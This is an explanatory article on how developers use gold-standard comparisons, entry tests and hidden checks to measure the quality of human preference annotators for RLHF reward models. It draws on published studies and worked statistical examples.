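# Gold-standard comparisons for checking human preference annotators

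## What preference annotators do and why their work is hard to check

A company pays preference annotators to read a prompt and two answers (sometimes more) written by a language model, and to pick the better one. The model's developer then uses these comparisons for training. For almost all of them, nobody has decided in advance which answer should win. Gold comparisons are test items that the developer mixes into the annotators' work. Experts or trusted annotators have already chosen the winning answer for these items, so the developer can check whether an annotator picks it.

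Developers need annotators because a language model first learns to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI narrowed that gap by using the judgements of about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

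### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The model writes two answers. Answer A is short and plain, while answer B is more exact and mentions the scattering of light by air molecules. An annotator reads both, consults the developer's instructions, and picks A. The developer keeps the prompt, the two answers and the choice. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the annotator prefers the winner, on a five- or eight-step scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. Lambert points out in the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be wrong, and the chosen one only less so. Ouyang and colleagues had their annotators rank between four and nine answers at a time, because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs from one reading of the prompt.

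The comparison next goes into the training of a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here exp(r) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. The chance that a person prefers A depends only on A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the annotators' choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the scores give A an 88% chance, the penalty is 0.13 if the annotator picked A and 2.13 if the annotator picked B. A careless click on an easy comparison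 therefore changes the reward model much more than a careful one.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains where the formula comes from. Each option has a hidden worth, the chooser perceives that worth with some random error, and the chooser takes whichever option looks best at the moment. A multiplier on the scores can represent how reliable the chooser is. At zero the person chooses at random, and at very high values the person always picks the better answer. The ordinary formula fixes this multiplier at one for everybody, so it can't distinguish a diligent annotator from a bored one. According to the survey, a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues did allow for lapses, by assuming that people follow the formula 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise.

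In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Annotators take no part in this stage, and the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for it in InstructGPT carried no human judgements. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats both methods as downstream uses of the same data. With either method, the choice of answer A affects the finished model only in combination with many thousands of other choices.

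### Why a bad annotator is hard to see

Now suppose that the annotator picked A without reading either answer. The stored comparison would look exactly the same.

A second opinion might help, but it costs money. Ouyang and colleagues give cost as the reason most InstructGPT comparisons went to only one contractor. For an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected answers from five annotators on just 5% of queries, to estimate how often annotators agreed.

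A second opinion also wouldn't settle much where people may reasonably differ. A parent might want answer A and a physics teacher answer B without either being mistaken. Ziegler and colleagues say that their queries have no unambiguous ground truth, and they often disagreed among themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people asked for a preference will often produce one on the spot without holding any opinion. When the researchers dropped the most inconsistent annotators from the data they studied, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So the choice of whose answers to keep can change what is recorded as the human view, and the data contain no independent truth for judging whether the new verdict is better.

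Liu, Wang and colleagues explain that the quality of the finished model is a late and noisy signal about any one annotator, because developers pool each person's answers with everyone else's, and often with AI-generated judgements. If 40 annotators shared the work evenly and one of them answered at random, that person would supply 2.5% of the comparisons and get about half of them right by luck. Roughly one comparison in 80 would be wrong because of that person. By comparison, Liu, Wang and colleagues cite reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets.

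The reward model is not much help in finding annotators' mistakes either. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted only 72% of the choices made by the annotators whose labels they were trained on. Disagreements between the reward model and an annotator are therefore common, and they may reflect a model error, an annotator error or a legitimate difference in taste.

Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons to train models to summarise texts, and the models largely learned to copy. They lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of the Reddit cases and 84% of the news cases. The researchers suspected that some annotators were checking mainly for copied sentences, because copying is a quick sign that a summary is accurate and annotators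 earn more by working quickly. They admit that they failed to detect this in time. But the instructions had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy and repetition and had not mentioned copying, so the annotators may simply have done as they were told. Nobody can tell from the trained model which explanation is right, or which annotators were responsible. The team also retrained its reward model while judgements were still coming in, so by the time the vendor spotted a poor annotator, some of that person's answers might already have been used in training.

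### Gold comparisons and the other checks

A gold comparison avoids these obstacles because experts have fixed its answer in advance. Suppose the prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of an email that moves a budget meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. Answer A reads, "The budget meeting is now on Thursday instead of Tuesday." Answer B is more gracefully written but says the meeting is on Wednesday. The experts have chosen A. The comparison appears in the annotator's ordinary queue and looks like the others. An annotator who reads the email will pick A, but one who judges by polish may well pick B. Kaufmann and colleagues report a finding that people judging model output tend to favour an assertive tone over factual accuracy, which takes more effort to verify. A single result is weak evidence about an annotator, because anyone can misread an email and a random guess is right half the time.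 Developers therefore look at the gold score, the share of gold comparisons on which an annotator gives the fixed answer.

Nearly all careful people agree on the email comparison, which makes it clear-cut, but they split on the blue-sky pair, which is close. A gold comparison is useful only to the extent that it is clear-cut, because a wrong answer on a close one is not evidence of carelessness.

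Several other checks go by similar names. They differ chiefly in where the expected answer comes from.

| Check | What happens | Where the expected answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gold comparison | The annotator judges an ordinary-looking comparison during paid work | Experts or trusted annotators, beforehand |
| Entry test | A candidate judges a batch of gold comparisons before any paid production work | Experts or trusted annotators, beforehand |
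| Expert review | An expert judges a sample of the annotator's finished comparisons | The expert, afterwards |
| Attention check | The item tells the annotator what to choose, for instance the first option | The instruction in the item |
| Duplicate check | The annotator meets the same comparison twice | The annotator's own earlier choice |
| Agreement between annotators | Several annotators judge the same comparison | The other annotators |

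Attention checks are the easiest checks to write, and survey researchers use them widely. They show that an annotator is reading, but not that the annotator can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they are easy to spot. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, compared them with gold comparisons in an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. For each kind of check, they compared annotators who got every check item right with those who missed at least one, measuring both groups' accuracy on the remaining comparisons. The gap between the groups was wider with gold comparisons, so those results better predicted the quality of a person's other work. The size of this advantage is uncertain because only 90 people were split between the groups, but its direction is expected, since judging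 a gold comparison takes the same skill as the job itself.

Agreement between annotators is an unreliable measure of quality, because people who share a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer, will agree often. The InstructGPT annotators, who had passed a screening test, agreed with one another 73% of the time. A second group from the same vendors took no test and agreed 77% of the time, but this is little evidence that the untested group was better.

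### An older idea, and a confusing word

Known-answer questions are older than preference annotation. By about 2010, researchers were paying strangers to do small tasks on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and they needed a way to tell who was doing the work and who was just clicking through. Liu, Cai and colleagues trace the technique to papers of that time. Le and colleagues (2010) studied people who judged the relevance of search results. Oleson and colleagues (2011) proposed generating new gold questions automatically from data that people had already labelled, with manual audits to guide the changes. *Users as Annotators* (2025) still lists known-answer tasks among the standard ways of estimating reliability, but adds that for preferences a true label often does not exist. A developer of language models therefore has to search for comparisons clear enough to serve as test questions,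 whereas nearly any item can serve when the job is to say what a photograph shows.

"Gold" has other meanings in this literature. A "gold reward model" is a reward model that stands in for the human judges in a simulation. Researchers treat its scores as the truth, train other models on its choices, and measure how far those models diverge from it. Ziegler and colleagues ran such an experiment with a product-review classifier, which they called a mock labeler. This work tests training methods, not whether annotators are paying attention. Developers also sometimes call the whole body of human judgements their gold standard, even though the quality of those judgements is in doubt.

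### What laboratories disclose

Public sources do not show how widely today's leading laboratories use gold comparisons. Lambert ranks the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the whole process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and nobody outside the companies knows what mix of human and AI judgements goes into the latest models. An outside vendor often recruits and manages the annotators and delivers the data in weekly batches, which makes the daily checking even harder for outsiders to see.

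*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall may be because the team revised the questions and made some of them harder. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Some questions cover the instructions a developer gives to the people who produce its data, and how it pays and protects them. None covers how the developer checks their work, so a company could earn full marks without mentioning a gold set.

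*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as saying that in 2022 they did not filter annotators by agreement or other direct measures of quality, apart from banning a few whose work was very poor. They chose people largely for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be about as good value for money as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one. Liu, Wang and colleagues say that the industry now relies mainly on expert review, whereas Liu, Cai and colleagues, an overlapping team, say that it relies on an honour code or on cumbersome expert checking. Neither paper counts how many companies use each method. As a sign that cheating happens, the second paper quotes a Reddit post by someone who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the annotation platform Outlier.

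The most complete accounts of working practice are still the papers OpenAI published between 2019 and 2022, when its teams were small and its researchers dealt with annotators directly. Newer evidence is mostly statistical theory, reanalyses of public datasets and experiments on people recruited online, with some journalism. It can show how well a check should work, but it seldom shows which checks a given laboratory runs today.

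## Choosing the comparisons and fixing their answers

A gold score measures agreement with whoever fixed the gold answers, so a developer has to decide whose judgement to use. In the published examples, the answers come from the researchers training the model, a few annotators the vendor already trusts, or a panel of outside experts. Developers rarely explain the choice. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, technical reports often justify such decisions only in part, or not at all.

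### Researchers as the reference

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, and they defined a good summary as one they judged good themselves. They hired annotators because they lacked the time to make all the comparisons. Before writing instructions, the researchers compared many pairs of summaries, hired a few people to do the same, and discussed the disagreements. Annotators who joined later began with paid training on a shared set of pairs. For some pairs, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

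Under this arrangement, a gold score measures how often the annotator makes the same choice the researchers would. But researchers often disagree with one another (see the agreement figures below).

### Trusted annotators as the reference

Scale AI, the vendor for Ziegler and colleagues, used a method that took less of the researchers' time. Scale taught the task to a few trusted annotators, who then judged a large pool of queries. When several annotators agreed on a query, Scale kept it as a benchmark item, with their shared choice as the answer. It also occasionally checked quality against a small set of gold answers from the researchers.

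Requiring agreement removes most close comparisons from the gold set, but some remain because annotators agree by chance. Suppose half the pool is clear-cut, so that each trusted annotator picks the better answer 95% of the time, and the other half is so close that each picks at random. Three annotators will agree on 86% of the clear-cut pairs and 25% of the close ones. About 23% of the gold set will then be pairs with no real answer. With five annotators who must all agree, that share falls below 8%.

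Extra votes help less when the voters make the same mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three annotators 77% of the time. If the three annotators' mistakes had been independent, the majority should have reached about 81%. Either the annotators shared some mistakes or the researchers' own answers were sometimes wrong. For instance, if trusted annotators all favored summaries with copied sentences, they would agree readily and produce a gold set that rewards copying.

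### A panel of outside experts

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, collected 1.17 million comparisons by asking people which of two images they preferred. To test the annotators, they first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs. Before starting work, each candidate had to match the artists' answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from this set.

Ma and colleagues report that the artists reached an "80% convergence rate". They explain convergence only as agreement among people who judged the same pairs. They don't give a formula, and the meaning of the test depends on which one they used.

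The most natural reading, that 80% of the artists on average sided with the majority, is probably wrong. Ma and colleagues also give a convergence of 59.9% for an older dataset, HPDv2, in which they say ten people judged each image. If ten people click at random on a two-way choice, about 62% of them on average will be on the majority side, because a random split is seldom exactly five to five. On this reading, the HPDv2 annotators would have agreed less than people clicking at random.

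Convergence may instead mean the chance that two artists choose the same image, which would be 50% if they clicked at random. A typical artist would then match the panel's majority on roughly 80% to 90% of the pairs, or 16 to 18 out of 20, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread. With a pass mark of 16, some of the artists could fail their own test. Or the figure may mean that the panel agreed on 80% of the pairs. That would leave 120 of the 600 pairs without an agreed answer, and a test of 20 would contain four of them on average.

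On each of these readings, the artists disputed a sizeable share of the gold answers, and Ma and colleagues do not report removing the disputed pairs. They also print two examples of finished comparisons, with "capability" scores between 68.0 and 73.5 for four of the 28 annotators. If these scores are percentages of gold answers matched, all four are below the 80% required to pass the entry test.

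Artists are an odd choice for setting the reference answers. The guidelines told annotators to pick the image they preferred, and the workforce included students, teachers and engineers. A candidate who concentrated well but had ordinary taste could fail for disagreeing with artists.

### How often experts agree

Studies in other fields show how much expertise helps people agree. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare pieces of work from their own occupations without telling them whether a person or an AI model had produced each piece. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. In *MKA* (2026), by contrast, people with relevant expertise checked AI models' professional work against narrow pass-or-fail criteria, which the researchers had filtered to focus on facts, figures and structure.

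| Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Authors, Ziegler and colleagues | Happiest of four continuations of a story | 62% |
| Authors, Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four summaries | 61% |
| Researchers, Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries, main sample | 73% |
| Researchers, Stiennon and colleagues | Hardest pairs: two summaries from one trained model | about 65% |
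| Researchers, Stiennon and colleagues | Easiest pairs: a model's summary against a person's | about 80% |
| Researchers, Stiennon and colleagues | Pairs that they had discussed with each other | about 95% |
| Professionals, Patwardhan and colleagues | Better piece of work in their own occupation | 71% |
| Expert raters, *MKA* | Whether the work meets one narrow criterion | 99.8% |

Two people who guess at random will agree 25% of the time on a four-way choice and 50% of the time on a two-way choice. Measured from those starting points, 62% on four options and 73% on two are about equally good, since both are a little under halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. Stiennon and colleagues also left out pairs on which either judge was indifferent.

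Hired annotators did not always do worse than the researchers. In the main sample of Stiennon and colleagues, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another, though the margins of error overlap. Ziegler and colleagues had less success: an author and an annotator chose alike on 44% of the story queries and 38% of the summaries. (The main text of their paper gives 38% and 46%, but the appendix lists those as the figures for two annotators, so the main text is probably mistaken.)

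These numbers can be used to estimate how many gold answers are wrong. Suppose every pair of summaries has a right answer, and two researchers make mistakes independently and at the same rate. To agree 73% of the time, each must be right about 84% of the time, so if one of them set all the gold answers alone, about one in six would be wrong. If the disagreements are matters of taste, those pairs have no right answer and don't belong in a gold set.

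Professional training does not guarantee agreement either. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), which tests a language model on German tax law, three evaluators with a background in the subject graded the same 20 statements. Their consistency was 0.367, where 1 is perfect. That is low for people judging legal content, though the figure is rough because it comes from only 20 statements.

The near-perfect agreement in *MKA* probably comes more from the narrow questions than from the quality of the raters. Ziegler and colleagues explain that broad questions divide honest people because a judge may have to decide whether an accurate but repetitive summary is worse than a fluent but incomplete one. They suggested asking annotators to describe a summary's faults instead, because two people who name different faults may still accept each other's. Someone choosing gold comparisons can likewise look for pairs in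 which only one answer contains a definite fault that anyone can check.

### Letting a reward model choose the pairs

Searching for such pairs by hand is slow. Liu, Cai and colleagues propose an automatic method based on two criteria. A gold comparison should have a nearly certain answer, and it should have the same format and come from the same distribution as the ordinary comparisons.

A simple model of the annotator shows why certainty matters. Let η, the effort rate, be the share of comparisons that an annotator judges with care, and suppose the annotator guesses on the rest. Let p be the chance that a careful person picks the gold answer. Then:

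P(annotator gives the gold answer) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

Let p be the chance that a fully careful annotator gives the gold answer. A guesser gives it 50% of the time, so the two differ by 45 points when p is 95%, but by only 15 points when p is 65%, as it might be on a close pair. When p is 50%, they don't differ at all, and no number of such questions will distinguish them. Liu, Cai and colleagues give an example of a pair with no certain answer: two long, fluent and very similar essays on the history of the bed.

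Gold items should be similar to the other comparisons, because annotators who recognise them can take care over them and rush the rest. The gold score would then reflect only how they handle the gold items.

The selection algorithm starts with the pool of comparisons waiting for annotation. A reward model scores both answers in each pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a predicted probability p̂ that people will prefer the first answer. The certainty of the pair is then:

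c = 2 × |p̂ − 1/2|

Equal scores give a certainty of 0. A lead of two points gives a p̂ of 88% and a certainty of 0.76. As the lead grows, the certainty approaches 1. The developer sorts the pool by certainty and takes the top n pairs. Since these pairs come from the ordinary pool, they should look like ordinary work.

To test the method, Liu, Cai and colleagues ran a reward model called Skywork on six preference datasets. On most of them, its predictions matched the recorded choices more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. Two other reward models gave similar results. This is good evidence that certainty identifies pairs that are easier to judge, but some of the data made the test easier. The researchers removed pairs from one safety dataset if both answers were safe or both were unsafe, and removed ties from another. In a third dataset, UltraFeedback,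 the recorded choices came from the AI model GPT-4, not from people.

An accuracy of just over 90% is also too low for gold answers that nobody checks, because four or five answers in a set of 50 pairs could contradict the recorded choice. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using the reward model only to list candidates and having experts make the final selection. A developer can also set a stricter threshold. The two gold comparisons in the researchers' experiment had a predicted preference above 99.99%, which requires the reward model to score one response more than nine points higher than the other.

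### Real gold comparisons against instructed ones

In the Prolific experiment, each of the 90 annotators judged nine pairs of answers to risky questions and picked the safer answer in each. Seven pairs were ordinary and two were checks. For 45 of the annotators, the checks were gold comparisons that the algorithm had chosen. The other 45 got attention checks, which were the same two comparisons with an added line telling them which answer to select. Everyone received £1, plus £0.50 if they got both checks right. The task description warned them that the bonus depended on a check that looked like the other questions.

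| | Accuracy on ordinary pairs: both checks right | Accuracy on ordinary pairs: at least one check wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold comparisons | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

With seven ordinary pairs, one mistake lowers an annotator's score by about 14 points. People who failed a real gold comparison therefore made about three-quarters of a mistake more than those who passed, while the gap for the instructed checks was about half a mistake. If about ten of the 45 people in each group failed, chance alone would typically shift each gap by about five points and the difference between the gaps by about seven. The observed difference is 4.1 points, so this experiment alone does not show that real gold comparisons are better.

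One of the instructed checks was also flawed. Its prompt asked how to use social media to hurt a former partner. The added line told annotators to select the answer that explained how, but the general instructions told them to select the safer answer. A conscientious annotator who followed the general instructions would fail the check and be grouped with the careless ones. This would tend to narrow the gap for instructed checks and make them look less useful than well-designed ones would be.

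The seven ordinary pairs were not typical of preference work. The researchers kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%, so that they could treat that choice as correct. This was a reasonable way to mark the answers, but it means the experiment tested whether clear-cut gold comparisons predict an annotator's accuracy on other clear-cut comparisons.

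### Clear-cut gold and close work

Ordinary preference work contains many closer pairs, because developers often take both answers from the same model, and such answers tend to be similar. Ziegler and colleagues say that pairs of similar outputs played a large part in their training for this reason. The researchers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues agreed on similar pairs only about 65% of the time.

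A low score on clear-cut gold comparisons is good evidence against an annotator, but a high score shows little more than attention and a basic grasp of the task. For example, suppose two annotators both read carefully. One is good at noticing small errors and agrees with a panel of experts on 70% of close pairs, while the other agrees on 52%, barely better than guessing. If both score 96% on clear-cut gold, their scores correctly show that neither is careless, but don't measure the difference in skill, which may affect most of the work they are paid for.

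Exam designers deal with this problem by avoiding easy questions. VU Amsterdam advises its teachers that a question measures skill best when between 30% and 80% of students get it right, because a question that nearly everyone answers correctly barely separates strong students from weak ones. Developers cannot copy this rule directly, because a preference comparison that divides careful people may have no right answer, whereas a hard exam question can still have one.

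Some comparisons are hard without being matters of taste. Suppose two answers add up a long invoice and one contains a small arithmetic error halfway down. People who skim will split between the two, while anyone who does the sum will choose the correct one. Stiennon and colleagues reached 95% agreement after discussion, which suggests that many disagreements arise because one person missed something the other can point out. But people can also agree because one side gives way, so the agreed answers may be wrong. Even so, experts should be able to build gold comparisons that test skill if they judge each pair separately, then discuss it, and keep it only when they can point to the deciding fault, though this takes time.

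A reward model is unlikely to find these pairs. If it doesn't detect the error in the invoice, it will give the two answers similar scores, the certainty will be close to zero, and the algorithm will skip the pair. The gold set will then consist of distinctions the reward model can already make, although the developer is paying annotators largely to supply the ones it can't.

The reward model's biases can enter the gold set in the same way. If it overrates long answers, some of the pairs with the widest score gaps will contain a long answer and a short one, and an annotator who always picks the longer answer will do well. Experts who review the list can remove pairs where the longer answer is worse, but to find useful pairs that the algorithm didn't select, they would have to search the rest of the pool, including pairs with small score gaps.

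### Finding and retiring wrong gold answers

Wrong gold answers do more harm than wrong ordinary labels, because each one counts against every careful annotator who meets it. The best evidence of wrong gold answers comes from the annotators' own responses. The annotation company Appen lets customers add what it calls test questions to their projects. According to its *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, customers can see what share of annotators missed each question and what share contested it as unfair or incorrect, along with any reasons they gave.

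Appen's *How to: Monitoring Test Questions* describes two cases in which every annotator disagreed with the gold answer. In the first, the gold label for a tweet was "Neutral" and the annotators chose "Negative". The tweet was plainly negative, so the gold label had to change. In the second, the annotators reported that a tweet had 11 likes, which didn't match the gold answer, probably because people had liked the tweet after the customer wrote the question. The gold answer to a preference comparison can also go out of date if the better response names the holder of an office or the latest version of a product.

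When annotators choose between two answers, a miss rate well above 50% is a strong warning that the gold answer may be wrong. In the formula for η and p, an annotator who guesses still gives the gold answer half the time, so the rate of gold answers falls below half only if p does, which means that careful people tend to prefer the other answer. If 15 of 20 people miss a gold comparison, guessing is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce a result at least that bad only about 2% of the time. However, a shortcut that misleads many people at once can also cause a high miss rate. For example, annotators who judge by polish may well miss the comparison about the budget meeting, although its gold answer is right. A high miss rate is therefore a reason for experts to reread the pair, not to reverse the answer automatically.

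Faults are harder to spot when the miss rate is, say, 35%, but another piece of exam practice helps. VU Amsterdam tells teachers that a question can be sound even if students score below chance on it, provided that students who do well on the whole exam also do better on that question. By the same reasoning, a gold comparison that mostly low scorers miss is probably just hard, while one that high scorers miss equally often is probably faulty or a close call. This test works only if most of the gold set is sound, because annotators' scores on that set determine who counts as a high scorer.

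Customers who find a bad test question on Appen's platform can correct its answer or disable it. The platform then updates the scores of everyone who missed it, and annotators who had failed because of it can go back to work. If too many people miss or contest the questions, Appen pauses the job and emails the customer. Customers can also hide the answers so that annotators don't learn which items are tests. This makes leaks less likely, but annotators can't contest questions they don't know are tests, so customers have to find the bad ones from the miss rates alone.

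A developer can catch some bad gold answers before any annotator sees them. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* tells customers to write a reason for every gold answer, referring to the instructions and explaining why the alternatives are wrong. An expert who struggles to write such a reason for a preference comparison has probably picked a close pair. Appen also lets customers accept several answers to a subjective question, for instance both "Slightly Positive" and "Highly Positive" for a cheerful tweet. If annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response, a developer can likewise accept any rating that favors the correct one. A plain choice between A and B doesn't allow this leeway, so the developer should leave out any pair for which both answers seem acceptable.

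### Balancing positions, surface features and topics

A gold set can be easy to pass without reading the responses, even if every gold answer is correct. If the correct choice appears first in 70% of the comparisons, an annotator who always picks the first response scores 70%. Appen recommends roughly equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers for this reason.

*Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) tested how the balance of gold answers affects annotators' work. Five groups of annotators sorted an online shop's search results into four categories. About 83% of the ordinary results belonged in the "Not Matching" category. The groups had the same instructions and pay, but the share of "Not Matching" answers in their gold items ranged from 8% to 84%. The annotators learned of their mistakes on gold items as they worked, so they could pick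 up any pattern in the gold answers.

Individual annotators were most accurate when the gold items were as skewed toward one answer as the work itself. They scored 79.0%, against 74.9% in the group with the most balanced gold items. But anyone could have scored about 83% by answering "Not Matching" every time, so individual accuracy is a poor guide to careful reading here. When the researchers took the majority answer for each result, the group with the most balanced gold items did better, with 87.67% against 85%. The gap is small and only 17 to 37 annotators in each group passed the training, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, it is plausible that people who learn from gold items that one answer is usually right start to expect it and overlook the exceptions.

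This finding seems to conflict with the advice of Liu, Cai and colleagues that gold comparisons should follow the same distribution as ordinary ones. Developers can avoid the conflict for answer position by randomising the order in all comparisons. The conflict is harder to avoid for surface features such as length. If longer answers win 65% of ordinary comparisons, someone who always picks the longer answer will score about 65% on a representative gold set. Balancing the gold set so that longer answers win half the time lowers that score to 50%, which makes the shortcut easier to detect, but it also makes the set less typical of the work.

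The Prolific experiment had a shortcut of this kind. In both gold comparisons, the safer answer was the one that declined to help with something harmful, so an annotator could pass by choosing whichever answer sounded like a refusal. But in the version that the researchers printed, the safer answer came second in one comparison and first in the other, so someone who always clicked the same side would have failed.

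Topics also need attention when a reward model selects the pairs, because the algorithm takes the most certain ones, and these may cluster in a few subjects, such as requests with one obviously dangerous answer. The gold comparisons would then miss a programmer's mistakes in judging code. Appen recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job, and Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest from a few tens to about a hundred. Spreading 50 to 100 gold comparisons over ten topics gives five to ten per topic, which is enough to reveal that an annotator is guessing throughout a topic but too few to measure skill in it. A developer can get this coverage by sorting the pool by topic and taking the most certain pairs from each.

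## Mixing gold comparisons into the work and keeping them current

Candidates can judge a batch of gold comparisons in an entry test, and working annotators can judge hidden ones mixed into their ordinary queue. Some developers also show annotators the right answer as soon as they respond.

### Entry tests

For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI hired annotators through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing platform. The model had to handle all kinds of requests, some of them sensitive, so the team wanted people who would notice such content and respond to it well. It assessed candidates in four ways:

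1. Candidates flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and answers, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own. "Sensitive" meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings.
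3. Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for tact, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The team wanted broad coverage but could not legally hire people by demographic group.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings, and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results.

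Only the ranking test consists of gold comparisons, and its 75% cutoff is demanding. In the earlier summarisation project, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of pairs. If the InstructGPT answers were about as hard to rank, a typical researcher would have narrowly failed a colleague's test, which is a good reason to keep the cutoff flexible. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* treats this kind of screening as a way to find people who will extend the designers' own judgement. The InstructGPT team similarly wrote that it was aligning the model to its own preferences. The test therefore excluded candidates with different tastes as well as careless ones.

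Other developers set higher marks. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes four entry tests. One had 42 questions and a pass mark of 80%, and another required candidates to match the team's answers on at least 27 of 31 questions (87%). *Trust or Escalate* (2024) collected human judgements to compare with those of AI judges. It tested candidates on ten examples written by hand, admitted those who scored above 80%, or at least nine right, and ended up with 21 annotators.

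A pass mark is hard to interpret without knowing how clear-cut the items are. A careful candidate who gives the gold answer 95% of the time on clear-cut comparisons has a 91% chance of getting at least nine out of ten. On closer comparisons, where the same candidate gives the gold answer 75% of the time, the chance falls to 24%.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a test for whole groups. The researchers were collecting preferences in five countries because they expected people to differ, so they used attention checks rather than excluding people for disagreeing with an expert. In one check, the prompt asked for a school science essay and only one response was an essay, while the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. These checks made up 9.4% of the training tasks. Each annotator had to complete ten tasks, so most would have seen about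 one check, too few to judge an individual. But annotators trained in groups of 500 from one country and language, and each group would have seen roughly 470 checks in total. A group had to pass at least 85% of its checks before starting production. All the instructions were in English, so a low score could be a sign that annotators in one country had not understood them.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, propose that candidates practise on summaries with known traps, such as wordiness or copied sentences, and get feedback after each one. Candidates could start work once they had rated at least ten summaries adequately, and a rating within one point of the experts' on a six-point scale could count as adequate. This should teach the task well, but it screens poorly if candidates can try as often as they like. If the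 experts' ratings are spread evenly over the scale, someone who rates at random will be within one point about 44% of the time and will collect ten adequate ratings after about 22 attempts.

### Hidden gold comparisons during production

An entry test measures annotators once, when they know they are being tested, and their later work may be worse. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from annotators who each labelled 200 images in a single session, with 10 attention checks mixed in. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but some annotators' accuracy changed considerably during the session. One who passed the attention checks improved over the first few images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers chose this case for its pattern, so it doesn't show how common such lapses are, but it does show that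 they can happen even when an annotator starts well and passes the attention checks.

Scale AI's system for Ziegler and colleagues is the most detailed published example of hidden checking for preference work. It ran as follows:

1. Scale's trusted annotators agreed on the benchmark items, all of which came from the original language model, before any training on human preferences.
2. Scale put these items in the freelance annotators' queue alongside real ones. At first nobody could tell the two apart, because both came from the original model.
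3. Scale kept a "confidence model" for each freelancer, a running estimate of how well that person did on the benchmark items.
4. The chance that the next item would be a benchmark item varied from moment to moment. It depended partly on how confident Scale was that the freelancer could judge a certain category correctly.
5. Scale stopped using freelancers who did badly on the benchmark items.

Scale also adjusted its quality checks as it went along.

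Neither company published the formula for the confidence model or the serving rates, but an invented example shows why the rate should vary. Suppose one item in four is a benchmark item for a newcomer, and one in 20 for an annotator with a long record of good answers. Another correct answer from the veteran would hardly change Scale's estimate, so it makes sense to give that person more real work. The drawback is that a veteran who starts to rush will go unnoticed for longer, because Scale would need 200 items to collect ten benchmark answers from the veteran, but only 40 to collect ten from the newcomer. A developer who uses varying rates should therefore set a minimum rate, however good an annotator's record is.

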